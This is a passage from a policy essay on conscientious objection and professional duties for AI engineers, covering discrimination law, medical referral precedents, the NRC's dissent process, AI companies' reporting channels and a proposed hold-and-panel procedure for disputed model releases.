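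Signing would also be risky. The proposal's author concedes that there is probably no completely safe way to verify a work email address, so an employer might discover who had signed. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and those on some American visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. A commenter objects that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replies that the laboratories still need their researchers, but accepts that a walkout may not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

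The proposal suggests that even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show governments that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't regulate itself. But a low number of signatures would be hard to interpret. Researchers might not sign because they think the work is safe, because they fear for their jobs, or because they don't trust the website. A government that wanted to leave the industry alone could choose an explanation that justified doing so.

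The closest thing to a successful precedent at an AI company is probably the staff protest that preceded Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. Google later withdrew that promise. Collective pressure may change a company's policy, but the company may reverse the change once the pressure ends.

### Telling the value of a duty from the value of protection

The evidence for protecting people who speak up is stronger than the evidence for giving them professional duties. Kokotajlo's refusal shows how much one person can reveal and how costly it can be to stay free to reveal it. The BCS survey shows that some employers punish staff who raise concerns, though it can't show how many. Dugan cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. An OpenAI executive told the New York hearing that she did not know whether that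 was why they were fired, and that the company's policies protect staff who report safety concerns.

The evidence for binding duties is less direct. Students excuse themselves by saying that someone else would take the job, some experiments in other fields found that codes improved decisions, and the medical developer's team routinely followed strict rules. None of these findings separates the effect of a personal duty from that of ordinary management or regulation. They justify testing a professional code but give little basis for predicting how well it would work.

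A better experiment would randomly assign professional developers to four groups. One would have protection from dismissal, one a duty backed by discipline, one both, and one neither. Participants would do paid work in small teams, and a manager would ask them to certify a test they knew was unfinished. Anyone who refused without protection would lose later paid work, and an outside panel could deny the same work to anyone who certified the test in breach of a duty. After each refusal, the manager could ask another team member, so the researchers could measure both how often individuals refused and how often refusals blocked the false certificate.

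The most informative comparison would be between the group with protection alone and the group with both protection and a duty. If they blocked false certificates equally often, the duty would have added nothing. If the second group blocked them much more often, the case for a professional code would be far stronger than it is now. The researchers should also ask each team to carry out an unpleasant but necessary safety test, to find out whether a duty makes people refuse work that the safety framework needs.

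Such a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in individual refusals from 50% to 60%. In total, that is about 15 times as many professionals as McNamara and colleagues recruited. Measuring refusals by whole teams would take even more people. Participants would also risk far less than an engineer who could lose unvested shares and a visa, so the results would be more useful for comparing the four arrangements than for predicting how many people would refuse at Anthropic or OpenAI.

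Companies could provide more realistic evidence by introducing a code to teams in random order while giving every team the same protection. An outside body would need to count how many models moved to the next stage with required tests unfinished. Counting refusals would be misleading, because if the code worked well, managers might stop asking for signatures that staff would refuse to give.

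## What protection conscientious objectors would need

A professional code would protect some engineers who refuse a task but expose others to professional discipline as well as dismissal. The engineer in version 3 refuses to write hazardous material for a weapons evaluation that the safety framework requires. At present she risks only her job. If a code obliged registered engineers to carry out required tests, her refusal would also be misconduct, and the professional body could end her career in the field.

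An objector would need protection from both her employer and the professional body. The professional body would not be bound by her employer's promise to excuse her, and an exemption in the code would not stop the employer from dismissing her. American discrimination law would help mainly against the employer, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers, unions and employment agencies but generally not bodies that only grant licences. Britain's Equality Act 2010 does cover bodies that award professional qualifications.

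Some philosophers would give her no protection at all, because she chose the job. They have made that argument most fully about doctors.

### Choosing a profession and accepting its duties

Julian Savulescu argued in *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006) that people who won't provide legal, beneficial care because it conflicts with their values should not be doctors. If each doctor's values determine what she offers, treatment depends on which doctor a patient sees. Savulescu also thought that people tolerate only familiar objections, and that nobody would excuse an intensive-care doctor who refused to treat patients over 70 because he sincerely believed they had already had a fair share of life.

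Savulescu and Udo Schuklenk (2017) later suggested three ways to guarantee patients access to services such as abortion and assisted dying. A country could abolish the right to object, select people without objections for the relevant specialities, or let people outside the medical profession provide the services. The third option shows how much their argument depends on doctors' monopoly, because a refusal matters less if the patient can easily go to somebody else.

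Ronit Stahl and Ezekiel Emanuel, in *Physicians, Not Conscripts* (2017), compared doctors with conscripts, for whom many countries first recognised conscientious objection. Conscripts who objected often had to do alternative service or go to prison. Unlike conscripts, doctors choose their profession, and they can choose a speciality, such as radiology, in which their work is unlikely to conflict with their conscience. Stahl and Emanuel think that a doctor who can't find such a speciality should leave medicine.

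Defenders of objectors often appeal to moral integrity, as Mark Wicclair does, while others argue from reasonable disagreement. Thoughtful people who know the same facts still disagree about abortion, so a profession that expels one side claims more moral certainty than it has. Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and philosopher, argued in 2008 for tolerance, understood as mutual respect for conscience, within limits. Both arguments are good reasons to excuse an objector when somebody else can do the work, but they are much weaker when a patient needs urgent treatment and no other doctor is available.

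The argument from choice also depends on people having known what they were choosing. Canada legalised assisted dying nationally in 2016, so a doctor who qualified in 2010 had not agreed to provide it. She could still leave medicine, but it seems unfair to say she accepted this duty when she joined.

An AI engineer's choice of job counts for more than a doctor's, partly because an engineer who dislikes her employer's tests can move to another kind of software without repeating ten years of training. Since 2023, recruits have also been able to read in published frameworks that developers test for weapons capabilities. But an AI engineer's duties change much faster than a doctor's, and taking the job can't mean accepting duties the company hasn't written yet.

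Licensing would strengthen the case against objectors, because it would give engineers something like the doctors' monopoly. A company can now ask any competent person to write the hazardous material, but if only licensed engineers could do it, each refusal would be more likely to leave the test unfinished. A licence would also make it harder to leave, since an engineer who lost it would lose her job and could no longer work in her field.

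As a fair compromise, the professional body could list the tasks that people may find objectionable and show the list to everyone who registers. An engineer's choice to join would then count heavily against an objection to a listed task, but very little against an objection to a task the body added later.

### What discrimination law already protects

Title VII requires an employer to accommodate an employee's religious beliefs unless that would cause the business undue hardship. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, counts moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views, even if she believes in no god (*Section 12*, 2021). Jenny Yang, a former EEOC chair, explains in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* that the belief can be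 unique to one person.

This test originally applied to conscripts. The EEOC (1980) regulation that adopted it cites *United States v. Seeger*, a Supreme Court decision about men who objected to military service. American employment law has used the conscripts' definition of belief for decades, although Stahl and Emanuel think it is a mistake to treat professionals like conscripts.

Title VII does not protect social, political or economic philosophies, or personal preferences. In one EEOC example, an employee won't cover a tattoo of her favourite band's logo and says the band is essentially her religion. Her passion for the band does not qualify because it has nothing to do with ultimate questions such as life, death, or right and wrong. Courts also look for a comprehensive system of belief rather than an "isolated teaching".

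That last requirement could protect some engineers but not others who refuse the same task. A pacifist who won't contribute to any weapon would probably qualify. A colleague with no wider creed may be equally sure that nobody should write instructions for a biological weapon, but a court might consider that conviction too isolated. If the engineer in version 2 objects to the release because she thinks the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, she is making a technical judgement, which Title VII doesn't protect.

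An engineer who qualifies can still lose her case if excusing her would cost her employer too much. For decades, employers could refuse any accommodation that imposed more than a minimal cost. The U.S. Supreme Court raised that standard in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not work on Sundays. An employer must now show that an accommodation would result in "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its ...". The American Bar Association notes that the court did not decide whether the Postal Service should have accommodated him. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that effects on colleagues count only if they affect the business, and that colleagues' hostility to a religion doesn't count.

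Suppose a company with annual revenue of $5 billion could pay an outside laboratory $500,000 to write the hazardous material. The company would have difficulty showing that this cost, 0.01% of its revenue, was substantial. It could show a substantial cost if nobody else could write the material and a release had to wait for months. According to an article in the National Law Review, an employer may also show undue hardship if an accommodation compromises workplace safety. Courts have also generally held that an employer doesn't have to break the law to accommodate a belief. If California's SB 53 in effect required the test, the company could not excuse the engineer by releasing the model without it.

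Britain protects philosophical beliefs directly, so an engineer in London needn't compare hers with a religion. The leading case is *Grainger plc v Nicholson*, in which an employee claimed that his employer had dismissed him because of his beliefs about climate change. A guide to Bermudian law, Appleby's *Artificial Intelligence In The Workplace* (2026), sets out the five criteria from that case:

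- The person must be sincere about the belief.
- It must be a settled belief, not just a view she has formed from the latest evidence.
- Its subject must be an important part of how people live.
- It must be serious, coherent and significant enough to deserve protection.
- A democracy must be able to respect it, so it can't offend human dignity or override other people's basic rights.

The second criterion also separates version 2 from version 3. An engineer who thinks that one model is too dangerous would presumably change her mind if better tests showed that it was safe, so a tribunal could call her view an opinion. A conviction that nobody should write instructions for a biological weapon doesn't depend on test results. But a qualifying belief would not automatically excuse an engineer from the task, because British law has no general duty to accommodate beliefs. She would have to show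 discrimination, and her employer could defend a rule that disadvantages people who share her belief if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Completing a safety test is clearly a legitimate aim, but the company would find it harder to justify insisting that she do the work when a willing colleague is available.

Americans whose objections are purely secular have one other possible protection, the National Labor Relations Act. The law firm Stinson points out that it may cover employees who raise concerns about workplace AI together. That would help engineers who wrote a joint letter, but it would help much less with a refusal, because the act generally doesn't protect people who keep working but decline part of their job. It also excludes supervisors.

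### Two people who don't have to use AI

Two Americans obtained exemptions in 2026 from using AI at work. One is Erin Maus, a software engineer at a large technology and entertainment company in North Carolina. She belongs to Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religion without a fixed creed. She asked for the exemption in April on environmental and ethical grounds, after consulting an employment lawyer and her minister. Her employer agreed in mid-May, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026). Gizmodo reports that she now writes and reviews her code by hand.

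Her case encouraged David Durman, who works on grant applications at the University of Kentucky, to make a similar request. He has been a humanist for about 30 years and believes people should stay in control of their own reasoning and moral decisions. The university had not required him to use AI, but he wanted to establish his position before it did, so that he wouldn't "appear disingenuous after the fact", he explains in WVXU's *Why a University of Kentucky administrator sought one of the first religious* (2026).

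The university approved Durman's request on 25 September, about a month after he asked the American Humanist Association for help. He may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that use it (Mollman, 2026, *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*). The university also reserved the right to review the arrangement as his job and the technology change.

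Maus and Durman were both exempted from using AI, not from building a frontier model. Their employers could excuse them and still get the work done, because people wrote code and edited grant applications by hand until recently. No court has ruled on either request. The cases show that some employers will accept a moral objection to AI, but they show little about what would happen to an objector at a company whose main product is AI.

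Refusals also differ in whom they harm. In 2019, the same humanist association condemned a federal rule that let health workers refuse services on grounds of conscience. Its director called it "morally reprehensible" to value religious restrictions over people's right to health care (American Humanist Association, *Atheists Denounce Trump Administration's Healthcare Exemption Rule*, 2019). The association can consistently defend Durman because nobody goes without a service when he edits a document himself. The engineer in version 3 is a harder case because, although she turns no patient away, the public loses a check on a dangerous model if her refusal leaves the test unfinished.

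Whittney Barth, who teaches law at Emory University, has proposed protection specifically for people who build AI. *AI’s Discriminatory and Divine Encounters in the Workplace* (Barth, 2025) considers a model based on the conscience laws that cover abortion in American health care. She told Van Witsen (2026), in *Q&A*, that technology workers would not have to fit their concerns into a religious framework. This would protect engineers whose convictions are serious but isolated. Barth thinks harm to third parties is less of a worry in technology than in health care. That is probably true of most AI work but not of safety evaluations, which exist to protect third parties.

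### How the protection could work

Protection modelled on Barth's proposal should cover everyone the professional code binds, including contractors, whom Title VII usually excludes. It should protect moral convictions, religious or not, but not technical disagreements or dislike of a project. It should also adopt the last Grainger criterion, so that an engineer could not refuse to fix a safeguard because she thought its failures would harm only people of another race.

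AI staff who agree to do contested work might need protection as well as those who refuse. The US Church Amendments of 1973 protect many health workers who refuse to take part in abortions, and also those who lawfully take part in them. If most of a team finds hazardous material abhorrent, a colleague who agrees to write it could suffer for it at work.

**Sincerity.** An employer can't see whether an engineer's stated beliefs are sincere, so it has to decide how strictly to test them. Suppose 100 people ask for exemptions and five are lying. A strict interview that catches 80% of the liars but wrongly rejects 10% of the sincere people would reject four liars and nine or ten sincere objectors. The EEOC generally presumes sincerity, and an article in the National Law Review warns employers to hesitate before demanding anti-AI religious texts or statements from spiritual advisers. A public employer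 could also violate the constitution by demanding such proof. Adams, Kocse and Houghton (2024), in *Religious Institutions Update*, describe a federal appeals court's decision against the University of Colorado, which had asked for proof of an organised religion's official doctrine before excusing people from a vaccine.

Inconsistent behaviour is better evidence. The law firm Seyfarth suggests that an employer might ask questions if somebody used AI to write a request to be exempt from AI. But people often fall short of their beliefs, so one lapse doesn't prove that a belief is insincere. The history of conscription suggests a less intrusive check: give objectors other work that is about as demanding as the task they declined. Someone who only wanted easier work would then gain little by lying.

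**Notice.** An engineer should object as soon as she knows she may have to do the task, ideally when she registers or joins a team, so that her employer could train somebody else. If each qualified person independently has a 30% chance of objecting, a company needs four of them to have a better than 99% chance that at least one will do the work. A company that trains only two people for a required test is partly responsible for the hardship it faces if both object.

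Early notice is risky for job applicants, because a company could quietly reject everyone who mentioned an objection. Title VII already forbids an employer to reject an applicant in order to avoid accommodating her religion, and secular objectors should have the same protection. This protection would need an exception for jobs that consist mainly of writing hazardous material, because an objector would refuse most of the work. An engineer who develops an objection later should still be able to raise it, but her employer could reasonably ask her to wait a few weeks for a replacement, provided she doesn't have to do the task she objects to in the meantime.

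An exemption for objectors needs to specify which tasks it covers, because almost all work at an AI company contributes to its models. Britain's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan* (2014). Two senior midwives objected to supervising and supporting staff who were caring for patients having abortions. The Abortion Act 1967 excuses objectors from participating in the treatment, but the court decided that "participating" meant taking part in a hands-on capacity, so the midwives still had to do their managerial work.

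Durman's terms draw much the same line, since he doesn't have to use AI himself but must work with people who do. On that model, the engineer in version 3 would not have to write the dangerous material or grade answers that contain it, but she would still have to maintain the computers that run the evaluation. This boundary will seem arbitrary to someone who thinks the whole evaluation is wrong, but a wider exemption could excuse the engineer from most of her job.

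The employer should also check whether it can change the task. A federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict for a worker who feared that a biometric hand scanner would give him the mark of the Beast. HR Dive notes that he could have recorded his hours another way. An AI developer might be able to test a model with harmless substitutes for some of the dangerous material, but it would need evidence that the results were equally informative.

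In version 2, the company could split the engineer's approval into two statements, one confirming that the required tests are complete and that she has reported the results accurately, and the other recommending the release. She could sign the first in good conscience and decline the second, and the company would still get the information it needs.

An objector should keep her salary and ordinary bonus, and her shares should continue to vest. The company could pay volunteers extra for an unpleasant task, but it would need to limit the amount. If it moved half of everyone's salary into a "safety testing bonus", an objector would lose half her salary even though no manager had formally punished her.

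On some visas, a foreign engineer who loses her job for objecting has 60 days to find another sponsor. Under Title VII, the EEOC normally has 180 days to deal with her complaint before she can demand the notice she needs to sue. She might have to leave the country four months before she could be sure of getting to court. A company could largely solve this by keeping objectors employed and paid until an independent reviewer decides the dispute, with a target of, say, 30 days. Congress could also lengthen the 60-day period for people with a pending complaint.

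An employee who brings a claim normally has to present evidence first. In *Devore v. University of Kentucky Board of Trustees* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky began by asking whether the employee had established a basic case that the employer must answer. Britain's Abortion Act likewise puts the burden of proving a conscientious objection on the person who claims it. A scheme for AI staff could divide the burden of proof according to which side has the evidence.

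| What is in dispute | Who should have to prove it |
|---|---|
| Whether the task conflicts with her conviction, and whether she gave notice | The engineer |
| Whether she is sincere | The employer, if it has an objective reason for doubt |
| Whether excusing her would cause substantial hardship | The employer |
| Whether the company punished her for objecting | The engineer must show that her objection contributed; the employer must then show that it would have acted anyway |

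**Remedies.** A successful objector needs her job and her registration back. Title VII allows courts to order reinstatement and back pay, but it caps most other damages at $300,000 even for the largest employers. That is about 15% of what Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. A new law should therefore count shares that would have vested as back pay. The professional body should also remove the finding of misconduct from her public record, where future employers would see it.

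**Confidentiality.** The company should tell an objector's manager which tasks the objector won't do, but the manager doesn't need to know her religion or philosophy. A small group should handle her reasons and keep them out of performance reviews. Publishing the number of objections each year would help outsiders notice if a particular test was troubling many of the people who run it. The company should combine figures from small teams, because in a team of two even the number could identify someone. The objector would need to protect information too. A reviewer with permission to see hazardous material could hear her case, so that she wouldn't have to describe the material to anyone else.

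### Duties that conscience should not excuse

Even generous protection would need limits. An objector should still have to report a serious danger she discovers, help in an emergency when nobody else can, and leave required safeguards switched on.

Some people would object to reporting itself. A pacifist who discovered that a model can design a new pathogen might fear that, if she told the government, the army would use the model to make weapons, and so see her report as contributing to the harm. The code could partly accommodate her by letting her report to a civilian body and requiring her to describe the danger without explaining how to reproduce it. If she still refused, the code should treat her silence as misconduct, because a willing colleague can write test material in her place but can't report something that only she has seen.

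The emergency rule has a precedent in the Abortion Act, which doesn't excuse anyone from treatment needed to save a pregnant woman's life or to prevent grave permanent injury to her health. An AI company might need an engineer to shut down a model that was attacking a hospital's computers, even if she had an exemption from working on that model. But executives who believe they are in a race might call every deadline an emergency, and use a rival's forthcoming release to override exemptions when they most want to ignore them.

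The rule should therefore apply only where people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the task would directly reduce that risk, and no willing person can do it in time. Each use of the rule should expire after perhaps 72 hours, and an outside reviewer should examine it. Commercial losses should never justify using the rule. An engineer might still refuse because she thought the emergency task was a grave wrong. Nobody could physically make her do it, so the rule would only determine whether the professional body could discipline her afterwards. A body that took conscience seriously might reprimand her without striking her off.

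The rule about safeguards distinguishes declining to work on a safeguard from interfering with it. In 2022 Google suspended and later fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said that one of its language models was sentient. Van Witsen reports that Lemoine's views came partly from his spiritual beliefs. Another engineer with such beliefs might think that filtering a model's answers or restricting its internet access wrongs the model. She could ask not to build the filter, but she should not be allowed to turn it off, because that would impose her conviction on everyone the filter protects.

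This distinction is less clear when a safeguard needs constant maintenance. If a filter needs weekly updates to keep working, an engineer who declines to update it may disable it as surely as one who deletes it. The code could require her to continue essential maintenance until a trained replacement takes over, even if she objects to the filter. To prevent the company from delaying the handover indefinitely, the code could require it, after 30 days, to find someone else or suspend the model that depends on the filter.

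That would still make her act against her conscience for up to a month, which is a real burden. It seems justified only if she accepted responsibility for the filter before she objected and letting it lapse would seriously endanger other people. She should not have to improve the filter or build a new one during that month. If she believes the filter endangers people, she can report it to someone with authority to replace it, who can compare the risks before anyone switches it off.

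## What referral would mean in AI work

When an employer excuses an engineer from a task, someone still has to decide what happens to the task and to the concern that made her refuse it. In medicine, an objecting doctor usually refers the patient to a colleague who will provide the service. Referral would work badly if an engineer refused to approve a release because a required test was unfinished, since her manager would get the signature from someone else.

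### The compromise in medicine

The philosopher Dan Brock defended the usual answer in *Conscientious refusal by physicians and pharmacists* (2008) and called it the "conventional compromise". According to a summary by Harvard Medical School, it lets doctors and pharmacists refuse a service if they tell the patient that the option exists, refer her to a willing colleague, and make sure the referral doesn't place an "unreasonable burden" on her. A pharmacist who won't dispense emergency contraception can send the customer to a pharmacy across the street, but if the next pharmacy is three hours away, the same refusal probably fails the third condition.

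Many objectors can't accept the second condition. A doctor who believes that abortion kills an innocent person may think that arranging one makes her an accomplice, much as someone who refuses to commit a burglary is still partly to blame if she recommends someone who will. Brock rejects this complicity objection.

One reply is that the law reserves these services for licensed professions, so a doctor who sends a patient away without help is using her privileged position to obstruct the patient. That is a good reason to put the patient's claim first, but it doesn't show that the referring doctor has no part in what follows.

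Another reply is that somebody else can make the referral. In 1998 the American Pharmaceutical Association adopted a policy that protected pharmacists' right to refuse and supported a system to get patients their prescriptions anyway. In Washington state, patients could call a free telephone line to find a pharmacy that would fill a controversial prescription, so the objecting pharmacist did not have to recommend anyone.

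Two policies of Ontario's medical regulator, the College of Physicians and Surgeons, required doctors who objected to services such as abortion, contraception or medical assistance in dying to provide an "effective referral". Goodridge and Jacobs, in *Doctors must provide ‘effective referrals’ for medical services they oppose*, explain that the doctor had to make the referral in good faith to a professional or agency that was available, accessible and willing to help. Three associations of physicians and five individual doctors challenged the policies under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms (York University's *CMDS v CSPO (Part 1)* (2018) describes the first stage of the case).

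The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the policies in May 2019. It agreed that they infringed the doctors' religious freedom but held that the limits were reasonable, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Blaney’s Appeals* (2019). The court emphasised that the policies gave people in Ontario fairer access to health care (Association of Ontario Midwives' *Victory for reproductive rights at the Ontario Court of Appeal* (2019)). It therefore accepted that referral can burden a doctor's conscience, but allowed the policies to require it for the patient's sake.

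Most American doctors accept a duty to refer, but a large minority do not. Curlin and colleagues published a survey of US physicians in 2007, with responses from 1,144 of 1,820 (63%). They estimated that 86% of physicians thought a doctor with a moral objection must still present all the options, and that 71% thought she must refer the patient to someone without the objection. The other 29% said no or were undecided, CBS News reports. Physicians who personally objected to controversial procedures were less likely to accept these duties. The survey measured opinions, not how many patients went without a referral, but it suggests that a duty to refer has the least support among the doctors who would have to carry it out.

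An AI company can mostly avoid this problem because an engineer's manager already knows who else is on the team, whereas a patient may know only one doctor. The engineer could promptly tell her manager that she won't do the task and leave the manager to find a replacement. She then wouldn't have to choose the person who does what she thinks is wrong.

### When to reassign and when to escalate

A patient who asks for a lawful treatment usually has a good claim to get it from someone. An employer has no similar claim to an unsafe release. The public resembles the patient more closely than the employer does, because safety frameworks exist to protect people outside the company. An engineer's refusal can protect those people or deprive them of protection, depending on what she refuses to do.

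Doctors also refuse some requests without any duty to refer. If a patient asks for a drug that would react dangerously with her other medicines, the doctor doesn't have to find a colleague who will prescribe it, because the standard the doctor is following binds the colleague too.

The engineer in version 1, whose company hasn't finished a required evaluation, is in that position if a professional code binds her. Her manager should escalate her concern to someone with power over the release instead of giving the form to a colleague. Nobody should approve the release until that person has decided whether the evaluation is required. The company can end the dispute sooner by finishing the evaluation.

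In version 2, where the company has met its framework, reassignment may be enough as long as the executives see the engineer's recorded concern before they decide. If she has evidence they haven't seen, such as a test result that suggests the model has crossed a threshold, her objection rests on more than conviction, and somebody should check whether the evidence changes what the framework requires.

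Version 3 is closest to the medical case. The engineer won't write hazardous material for a required weapons evaluation, so somebody else must write it. She should hand over any ordinary work she has already done, such as the software that records the results. If her manager can't find a replacement, the developer has to delay the model's release, because releasing it without the evaluation would create version 1.

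| The engineer's refusal | What happens to the task | What happens to the concern | Does the release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: she won't approve a release with a required test unfinished | Nobody does it until the dispute ends | It goes to someone with power over the release | Yes |
| Version 2: she objects to a release that meets the framework | A willing colleague may do it | It goes on record, and executives read it before deciding | No, unless she has new evidence about a rule |
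| Version 3: she won't write material for a required test | A willing colleague must do it | It goes on record if she wishes | Only if the test is late |

A manager who wants the release will be tempted to treat version 1 as version 2. He might call the engineer's objection a difference of opinion and ask someone else to sign. The person who sorts objections therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on how strongly the engineer feels or how politely she objects. A good test is whether a colleague who did the task would break a rule, assuming the engineer has her facts right. If so, the task should not be reassigned until someone has checked the facts.

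### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a formal process for staff to dispute its technical decisions. The process distinguishes between decisions already made and those still in draft. Staff can challenge an established position by filing a Differing Professional Opinion under the procedure in an agency directive (NRC, 2023).

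The employee normally has to discuss the issue informally first. She then describes the agency's position, her own, and what might happen if the agency doesn't adopt her view. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the dispute. She can suggest members, and the panel normally includes one of them. The chair can't be her immediate supervisor or that person's supervisor. She and the panel agree on a written summary of the issues. The panel should ignore her qualifications and any possible motives.

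The panel only advises. The head of the office or region that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, usually makes the decision. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal.

Filing an opinion doesn't automatically suspend the disputed decision. Senior officials should act sooner if the opinion appears to raise an immediate danger to the public, but otherwise the agency can carry out the decision during the review. The programme protects an employee's freedom to argue against a decision, but if she loses, she can't refuse work that the final decision assigns to her, even if she still disagrees.

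A case from the Palo Verde nuclear plant shows why the lack of a hold can matter. One of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence let the reactor run for up to ten days with one generator unavailable, but the repair would take much longer. The owner asked to extend the limit to 21 days, and later to 62, and the NRC agreed both times. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC official who oversaw the inspectors at Palo Verde, filed opinions against both approvals.

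*NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that the panel had one member from Pruett's list and three chosen by management. The panel found that the owner's risk assessment had unrealistically assumed that all the other emergency equipment would work. It also found that NRC staff had not independently checked the assessment for the first approval and that, under the agency's guidance, they should not even have considered requests for more than 14 days. A majority still concluded that the approvals were right, and the office director made the final decision in June 2017.

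Lochbaum was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and he plainly thinks Pruett should have won. But a panel can reasonably find that colleagues did sloppy work and still agree with their conclusion. Even if Pruett had won, the decision might have come too late. The NRC's later target for resolving an opinion was 135 business days, or about 27 weeks, about three times as long as the 62 days in dispute.

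The NRC has since tried to speed up the process. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports a new target of 11 to 21 business days. Staff rank each dispute by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue, and let the reviewers set aside their other work. Mike King, the executive director for operations, promised that reviews would be just as thorough. That may be hard, since the old timetable gave the panel 75 business days for its report alone. The NRC had piloted the changes on only two disputes, both about drafts, and the reviews took an average of 7.5 business days.

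The NRC has a separate non-concurrence process for staff who disagree with a draft, and it is a better model for version 2. It is designed for documents that several offices must approve before the agency issues them, so a dissent can reach the people making the decision. In one case, NRC staff proposing changes to reactor inspections told the commissioners that a colleague had formally disagreed with part of the plan. An AI company could do the same by attaching the engineer's concern to the papers for a release.

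### Reporting channels at AI companies

Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026, the engineer in version 1 can describe the same problem in two ways. OpenAI (2026) lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an "AI Safety Concern", but it also counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. It handles the two kinds of report differently.

For a misconduct report, OpenAI aims to reply within two business days and give an update within 30 days. If the allegation is credible, an investigation team gathers documents, interviews people and tries to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which reviews it with experts and may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for that review and doesn't consider it a formal investigation. The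 review is meant to check that the right people are deciding with enough information, so it may end without anyone saying whether the engineer who raised the concern was correct.

She would be wise to report a deliberately skipped evaluation as both. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against anyone who refuses to participate in misconduct, so calling the omission misconduct might protect her refusal as well as her report. Her position is weaker if the manager sincerely believed the test was optional, because he may not have violated the policy intentionally. In version 2, the policy protects her for raising a concern in good faith but not for withholding her signature.

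OpenAI's policy also covers contractors and lets people report anonymously. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the previous version, so it knows the subject well but also has a stake in the improvements. The policy provides neither a hold on disputed work nor an appeal when Compliance closes a safety concern.

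Anthropic's channel is narrower. AIWI notes that it covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leaves other misconduct to separate policies, which were not public at the time of AIWI's review. AIWI thinks the channel is also open to research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. That would be useful because an outside tester may be the first to notice a missing result.

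Outsiders know much less about Google DeepMind's channels. *Call on AI Companies*, an open letter by campaigners, listed the company among the developers without a public whistleblowing policy. The letter also listed Anthropic, which has since published its rules on noncompliance. In a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI reported having private policies. A private policy may work well, but an engineer considering a job can't check who would hear her concern.

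| Channel | Who decides | How fast | Does the disputed work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, Differing Professional Opinion | Usually the head of the office that took the disputed position, with an appeal above | Target of 11–21 business days since March 2026 | Not automatically |
| OpenAI, misconduct | An investigator makes findings, then agrees the outcome with a manager | Reply within 2 business days and an update within 30 days | No automatic hold |
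| OpenAI, safety concern | Compliance reviews it and may pass it to senior leaders or the board | No stated deadline | No automatic hold |
| Anthropic, suspected breach of the framework | The company investigates; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer keep the final say on risk | The board gets quarterly updates | A report does not take the release decision away from them |

A 30-day update is reasonable for an accusation of fraud, but it is little help to an engineer whose manager wants a signature by Friday. These channels mainly pass on information. To make a duty to refuse effective, a company would also need a way to pause a single decision briefly.

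### An illustrative procedure

The illustrative procedure below uses the NRC's panel and adds a hold and a binding decision, which the NRC doesn't have. It assumes that a professional body for AI staff exists, and the time limits are guesses at what would be workable. Day 0 is the day the engineer refuses, and all days are working days.

1. On day 0, the engineer files a one-page objection. She names the task, the rule she thinks it would break and the facts that would make it a breach. If she objects on grounds of conscience, she says so. Her manager can't give the task to anyone else yet.
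2. By the end of day 1, a screening officer outside the release team asks whether a colleague who did the task would break the rule if the engineer has her facts right. If so, the officer puts the release on hold. If not, the manager can reassign the task, and the officer attaches her concern to the release papers.
3. By day 2, the officer sets up a panel for any objection that led to a hold. The engineer picks one member, the company picks another, and the professional body supplies the chair. All three can see the confidential test results.
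4. By day 6, the panel decides whether the framework required the test, whether the test is finished, and whether the responsible officer had recorded a valid exception before the engineer refused. Its answers bind the company.
5. By day 8, either side can appeal to a board committee, which sits with a second outside reviewer. The committee can overturn the panel only if that reviewer agrees.
6. By day 13, the committee gives its decision with written reasons.

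If the panel agrees with the engineer, the hold lasts until the company finishes the test or wins its appeal. If the panel agrees with the company, the hold ends at once unless the chair thinks the engineer has a strong case for appeal.

Suppose the engineer refuses on a Monday, the release is due that Friday, and the unfinished test needs eight more working days. The screening officer imposes the hold on Tuesday. The following Tuesday, the panel rules that the test was required. The company can appeal, but by Thursday it has the test results and no longer needs to. If the results are acceptable, it can release the model on Friday, one week late. If the panel had ruled against the engineer, the company could have released the model on the day of the ruling, two working days late.

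The hold should cover only the step in dispute. Other engineers can continue the test, fix bugs and prepare the release. The chair also needs the power to lift the hold within hours if waiting would be more dangerous than going ahead, as it might be if the new model would replace one that criminals were already misusing.

If the panel finds that the release complies with the framework, the engineer who objected still shouldn't have to sign, a deliberate departure from the NRC's rule. A colleague can then approve the release without breaching a duty. The engineer's remaining objection is like the one in version 2, so the company can reassign the task and keep her concern on record. The professional body shouldn't discipline her for being wrong if she had reasonable grounds.

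Giving outsiders confidential results may be the hardest part for a company to accept, but it wouldn't be entirely new. GovAI explains that Anthropic has promised an independent review if it heavily redacts a risk report on one of its most capable models. A panel would need to see much less than such a review requires, often just the framework's text and the records of a single test.

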